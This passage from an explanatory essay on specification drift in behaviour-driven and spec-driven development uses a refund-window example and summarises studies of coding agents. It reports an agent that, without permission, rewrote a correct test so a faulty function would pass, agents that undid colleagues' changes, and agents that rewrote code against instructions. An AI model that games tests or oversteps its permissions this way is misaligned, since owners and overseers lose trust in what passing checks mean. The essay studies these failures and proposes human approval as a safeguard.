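| A programmer carried out the owner's decision but forgot the scenario | 14 days | 14 days | refund | fail |
| A programmer typed 14 by mistake | 30 days | 14 days | refund | fail |
| The owner chose 14 days and told nobody | 14 days | 30 days | refund | pass |
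| Everyone switched to 14 days, then the owner saw the refusals | 14 days, with exceptions | 14 days | refusal | pass |

A check fails in the same way whether the scenario is outdated or the programmer made a mistake. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* had seen code and specifications diverge. The study distinguishes "implementation drift", where an agent departs from the specification, from "spec decay", where the specification falls behind the code. It concludes that a check can show that the two disagree but not which is wrong.

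When only the owner's wish changes, there is no failing test to investigate, because test results depend on the scenario, its step definitions and the software, not on what the owner wants. In the earlier notation, *W* changes while *A* stays the same. A file that was sound and complete on Monday can, by Tuesday, require refunds the owner would refuse, even though nobody has edited anything.

### An agent meets a failing scenario

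A coding agent that finds the day-20 scenario failing can make the step pass either by setting the software back to 30 days or by rewriting the scenario for 14 days.

Engineers at Meta ran into this problem with an agent that repairs failing tests. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (2025) reports frequent complaints that the agent had undone a colleague's change or otherwise altered the software when it should have updated the test. The team added a check that rejects repairs which closely resemble an undo. The check would protect the owner's decision to cut the window, but it would also reject a correct undo if a programmer had typed 14 by mistake.

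An agent's past experience can also mislead it. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a coding agent repaired ten outdated tests and saved a note about updating tests when a certain kind of function changed. It then encountered a correct test for a faulty function, which sent a payment for review only if all fraud signals were present, when any one should have been enough. The agent didn't have permission to edit the function. In all 12 runs with such a note, it rewrote the test so that a payment with one fraud signal would never go to review, but it didn't do this in any of the 12 runs without a note. Similarly, an agent that has just changed six refund scenarios from 30 days to 14 might assume that a seventh failing scenario is outdated too, even if the failure reveals a real fault.

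The shop can record dated decisions beside the rule, for example "The owner cut the window to 14 days on 3 March". An agent that finds an older scenario that conflicts with this note has good reason to update the scenario. Without such a note, the agent should ask.

### The work of keeping scenarios current

In 2017, Binamungu, Embury and Konstantinou surveyed 75 BDD practitioners in 26 countries for *Maintaining Behaviour Driven Development Specifications*. Parts of some teams' systems were effectively frozen because finding and changing all the scenarios about them was too much work. Duplicate scenarios were one cause. Of the respondents, 61% said duplicates can make specifications hard to extend or change, 49% said they slow down test runs, and 43% said they make specifications harder to understand. One team had given up BDD because the code underneath the scenarios became harder and harder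 to read, even though the scenarios stayed readable.

Most respondents considered the duplication in their own files manageable. But 40% looked for duplicates by hand, and 17% had stopped trying to manage them. The researchers recruited largely through BDD discussion groups and projects, so they probably reached few people who had abandoned BDD in frustration.

In the refund file, the 30-day limit might appear in scenarios about late requests, sale items and gift cards. A text search for "30" won't find a scenario about a parcel that arrived "nearly three weeks ago". *Given, When, Then, Again* (2026) reports that Binamungu and colleagues later found duplicates by running scenarios and comparing the steps they executed. This can match scenarios that are worded differently but do the same thing. They tried it on only a handful of projects.

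In *Demystifying the adoption of behavior-driven development in open source projects*, Zampetti, Visaggio and colleagues (2020) found BDD tools in about 27% of 50,000 popular open-source projects. They then tested statistically whether changes in one kind of file help predict changes in another in 20 Ruby projects. In about 37% of cases, the scenarios and their supporting files changed along with the software, often at the same time or afterwards.

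The other 63% aren't necessarily out of date, since many code changes don't affect behaviour. It is more worrying that most of the 31 developers in the survey wrote tests during or after coding, when in BDD the scenario should come first. Someone who updates a scenario to match finished software may record a mistake as a requirement.

Specifications written for coding agents may go stale even faster. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* examined 266 active projects and found that 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit (saved version). This figure overstates how many specifications were never updated, because some tools write a new file for each change and moving a file hides its earlier history. About 78% of the specifications contained details of how to build the software, and three quarters of these named things like functions, file paths or library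 versions. Such details can become wrong when a programmer reorganises the code, even if customers notice no difference.

It is harder to say how often the wishes themselves change. The survey in which firms named moving targets as a problem counted complaints rather than changes, and some of the late requirements in SWE-Clar's freelance conversations may have been old wishes that the client hadn't mentioned yet. Even a low rate would add up. If each of 40 scenarios had an independent 2% chance per month of no longer matching what the owner wants, about nine would be expected to be wrong after a year (40 × (1 − 0.98¹²) ≈ 8.6).

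### Criteria that change during grading

People also change their minds because they see results. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*, a study of nine practitioners who build products with language models. Each participant had up to 40 minutes to check the work of a model that had picked out well-known people, companies and other names from 100 tweets and described each in a sentence. They used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria and wrote automatic checks for those criteria while the participants marked outputs as good or bad.

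Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had started with the rule that every name the model extracted must be a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names be proper nouns. Another participant saw that the model sometimes turned the hashtag "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that was acceptable, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

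One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. Anyone who used those grades to choose between automatic checks would have fitted the checks to an opinion the participant no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that people's criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend partly on which outputs people happen to see. Their study was too short and small to establish this, and because the researchers supplied the task, participants may have been forming their criteria for the first time. People with real customers might begin with firmer views, though they would also see more surprises.

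In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), people again refined their criteria and added new ones after seeing outputs, and were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability. The study raises the question of whether this was real drift or just a reaction to those particular outputs. Outside the laboratory, some practitioners of spec-driven development also report that their intent kept developing as they built.

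If an owner's wishes depend partly on what the agent does, a specification written before the agent has handled any requests can't be complete, because some of *W* doesn't exist yet. For example, the owner may learn only from reading the agent's emails that three apologies in one message are irritating. Such changes in wishes also affect scoring a specification against past cases, which assumes that the owner would judge those cases the same way today.

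But some criteria are less likely to drift than others. Seeing a hundred refunds is unlikely to change the owner's view that customers shouldn't get back more than they paid. The owner can settle rules like that in advance and leave rules about tone, leniency or what counts as a fault open to revision.

A changed criterion isn't always better, either. The participants who went from "all" to "most" may have realized they had been too strict, or they may have got used to mediocre work. If the owner starts accepting late refunds because the agent is usually late, someone should ask whether customers would accept them too.

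### Agents that follow outdated files

An outdated sentence in an instruction file such as AGENTS.md has no step definition that could fail. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of three such sentences from real projects. Two models worked on 22 repair tasks with the outdated sentence, a corrected one or neither, for 732 runs in total.

One sentence gave a command for running the tests in a folder that had since moved, and agents used the old location in 78 of 80 runs. The command ran no tests, but the computer reported success because of how the agents had shortened the output. In 19 of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 40 runs, the agent's first check of its own repair tested nothing.

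The agents usually noticed the mistake and found the right folder, and they fixed the bug in nearly every run. With the outdated command, Sonnet 5.5 made roughly two more tool calls per run, an increase of a third. The researchers detected no such increase for the other two sentences. But no agent corrected the file, so the next agent would run into the same mistake.

A missing folder at least produces a message, but if the refund agent reads that customers have 30 days and pays on day 20, the payment succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

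Agents tend to follow an outdated instruction file even when they can see that it conflicts with the code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one coding convention and the existing code used another. In 160 runs, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs and still usually followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed.

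Xu and Wu then added a sentence to the user's own settings, telling agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report every inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, and the rewriting stopped.

This worked because the researchers had made the file the outdated source in every project. In spec-driven development, people are supposed to change the specification first, so an agent that gives priority to the code may keep the old 30-day limit after the refund shop's owner updates the file to 14 days. The request to report inconsistencies is safer because it helps whichever source is wrong. With the added sentence, both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs.

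### Whether scenarios fail visibly

Supporters of BDD argue that executable specifications resist drift because an outdated scenario fails when someone runs it. Alcântara Júnior and colleagues describe scenarios as "living documentation" that can evolve with the software if people maintain and run them continuously.

An executable specification has an advantage over a plain instruction file because its scenarios fail when the code no longer matches them. If a programmer sets the refund limit to 14 days, the scenario for a return on day 20 fails. But no code checks the sentence at the top of the refund file, "Customers can return an item within 30 days of delivery". After someone updates the scenario to match the new limit, every step passes again, and agents still read the outdated sentence.

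The advantage also depends on which examples the owner chose. Suppose the file contains only two tests of the time limit: a refund for an order that arrived 10 days ago and a refusal for one that arrived two years ago. Any limit from 10 to 729 days passes both, so cutting the limit from 30 days to 14 causes no failure. Testing for a refund on day 30 and a refusal on day 31 would catch any change, because a shorter limit fails the first test and a longer one fails the second.

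Outdated tests that still pass are common in real projects. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 314 changes to Java projects in which developers altered both the software and its tests. In 66% of these changes, the developers rewrote at least one test that still passed. In one example, a test of a web-page formatter removed all line breaks before comparing the results, so it couldn't detect that the line breaks had changed.

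Shang and colleagues then gave agents the changed software with the old tests and asked them to bring the tests up to date. They scored the agents with F1, which combines the share of an agent's changes that were needed with the share of needed changes that it made:

| Kind of test | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Existing test that now fails | 60% |
| New test needed for new behaviour | 53% |
| Existing test that still passes but is outdated | 36% |

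The agents mostly waited for a test to fail and then repaired it, so this approach can't catch an outdated test that still passes. They were scored against the original developers' changes, so they lost points for sensible changes the developers hadn't made. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. But even a better model can't infer from the day-10 scenario that the owner now wants a limit of 14 days.

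### Agents that edit the specification

An agent can also keep a specification and its software consistent by editing the specification. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) describes a large change to a program of 717,000 lines. An agent wrote a specification for the change, which covered 110 files. In repeated sessions, it compared the specification with the existing code, listed the defects it found and rewrote the text. It made about 85 corrections (some records were lost), and the scope grew to 160 files. In the fourteenth session, it found nothing more to correct, so the specification stopped changing.

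The growth from 110 files to 160 suggests that the sessions uncovered real omissions. But the agent compared its text with code, not with anyone's wishes. If a typing mistake had set the limit in the refund shop's software to 14 days, an agent working this way might "correct" the specification from 30 to 14. The specification and the software would then agree, but the only written evidence of what the owner wanted would be gone.

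Developers can avoid a mismatch between code and specification by regenerating the code whenever the specification changes. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* treats the code as disposable and recommends that people review the specification instead. It warns that an error in the specification passes into every new version of the code. If the specification still contained an outdated limit of 30 days, regenerating the code would bring the limit back even after a programmer had fixed it by hand.

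The shop should therefore let agents propose changes to scenarios but require a person to approve any change in what customers experience. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, used a similar policy for a personal collection of files that three AI tools edited daily. The tools could add to the records freely but needed explicit permission to change a rule.

### What drift detectors compare

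Several tools look for drift without waiting for a scenario to fail. *Codified Context* (2026) describes one that runs at the start of an agent's session and warns if someone has changed code without updating the related specification. The developer wanted it because outdated documents had led agents to write conflicting code at least twice. In one case, the agent connected a game's damage calculations to an obsolete part of the program. The tool checks only which files have changed, so harmlessly tidying the code could also trigger a warning.

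*The Spec Growth Engine* (Grabowski, 2026) proposes a stricter check. Each part of a program has its own specification, which lists the other parts it may use. The system refuses a change if the code uses an unlisted part or if a file belongs to no specification. Grabowski claims that this makes drift "a structural impossibility". That is too strong, because these checks would miss a change to a number in the code from 30 to 14, which adds no new connection between parts. The system also only gives a warning when a specification promises a behaviour that has no test.

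A model can also compare meanings. In *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026), one agent summarises a code change as a list of tasks, and the system compares that list with what the developer seems to have wanted to produce a drift score from 0 to 100. The comparison could reveal that an agent asked to shorten the return window had also changed the gift-card policy.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested how well a model could find outdated statements across a whole collection of files. The answer key contained 47 real errors and 20 planted ones. A single audit by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half of the known errors on average, and at least 93% of what the audits reported was correct. The test probably favoured errors that models can detect, because an earlier audit by a model had already found 22 of the 47. A different kind of outdated statement also appeared within one to nine days of each new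 automatic check.

For the refund shop, the methods would work roughly as follows:

| Method | Compares | Notices a 14-day limit in the code alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | examples and behaviour | if an example falls on days 15 to 30 |
| *Codified Context* | edits to code and to specifications | yes, but not what changed |
| Grabowski | listed and actual connections | no |
| *From Code Review to Code Critique* | apparent request and finished change | if the developer hadn't asked for it |
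| Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's audit | documents, files and their history | perhaps |

None of them would detect that the owner had chosen 14 days and told nobody. To catch that, the shop needs information from people. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* recommends tools that draft updates from sources such as support tickets, for a person to confirm. A run of tickets in which staff overrule the agent on day 20 would strongly suggest that the specification is out of date.

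The shop can also ask the owner to judge ten randomly chosen recent requests each month without seeing what the agent decided. If a fifth of requests arrive between day 15 and day 30, the chance that the sample includes at least one of these is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the owner refuses a request that the agent paid, the owner may have made a mistake, or may have changed the policy weeks ago without thinking to mention it.
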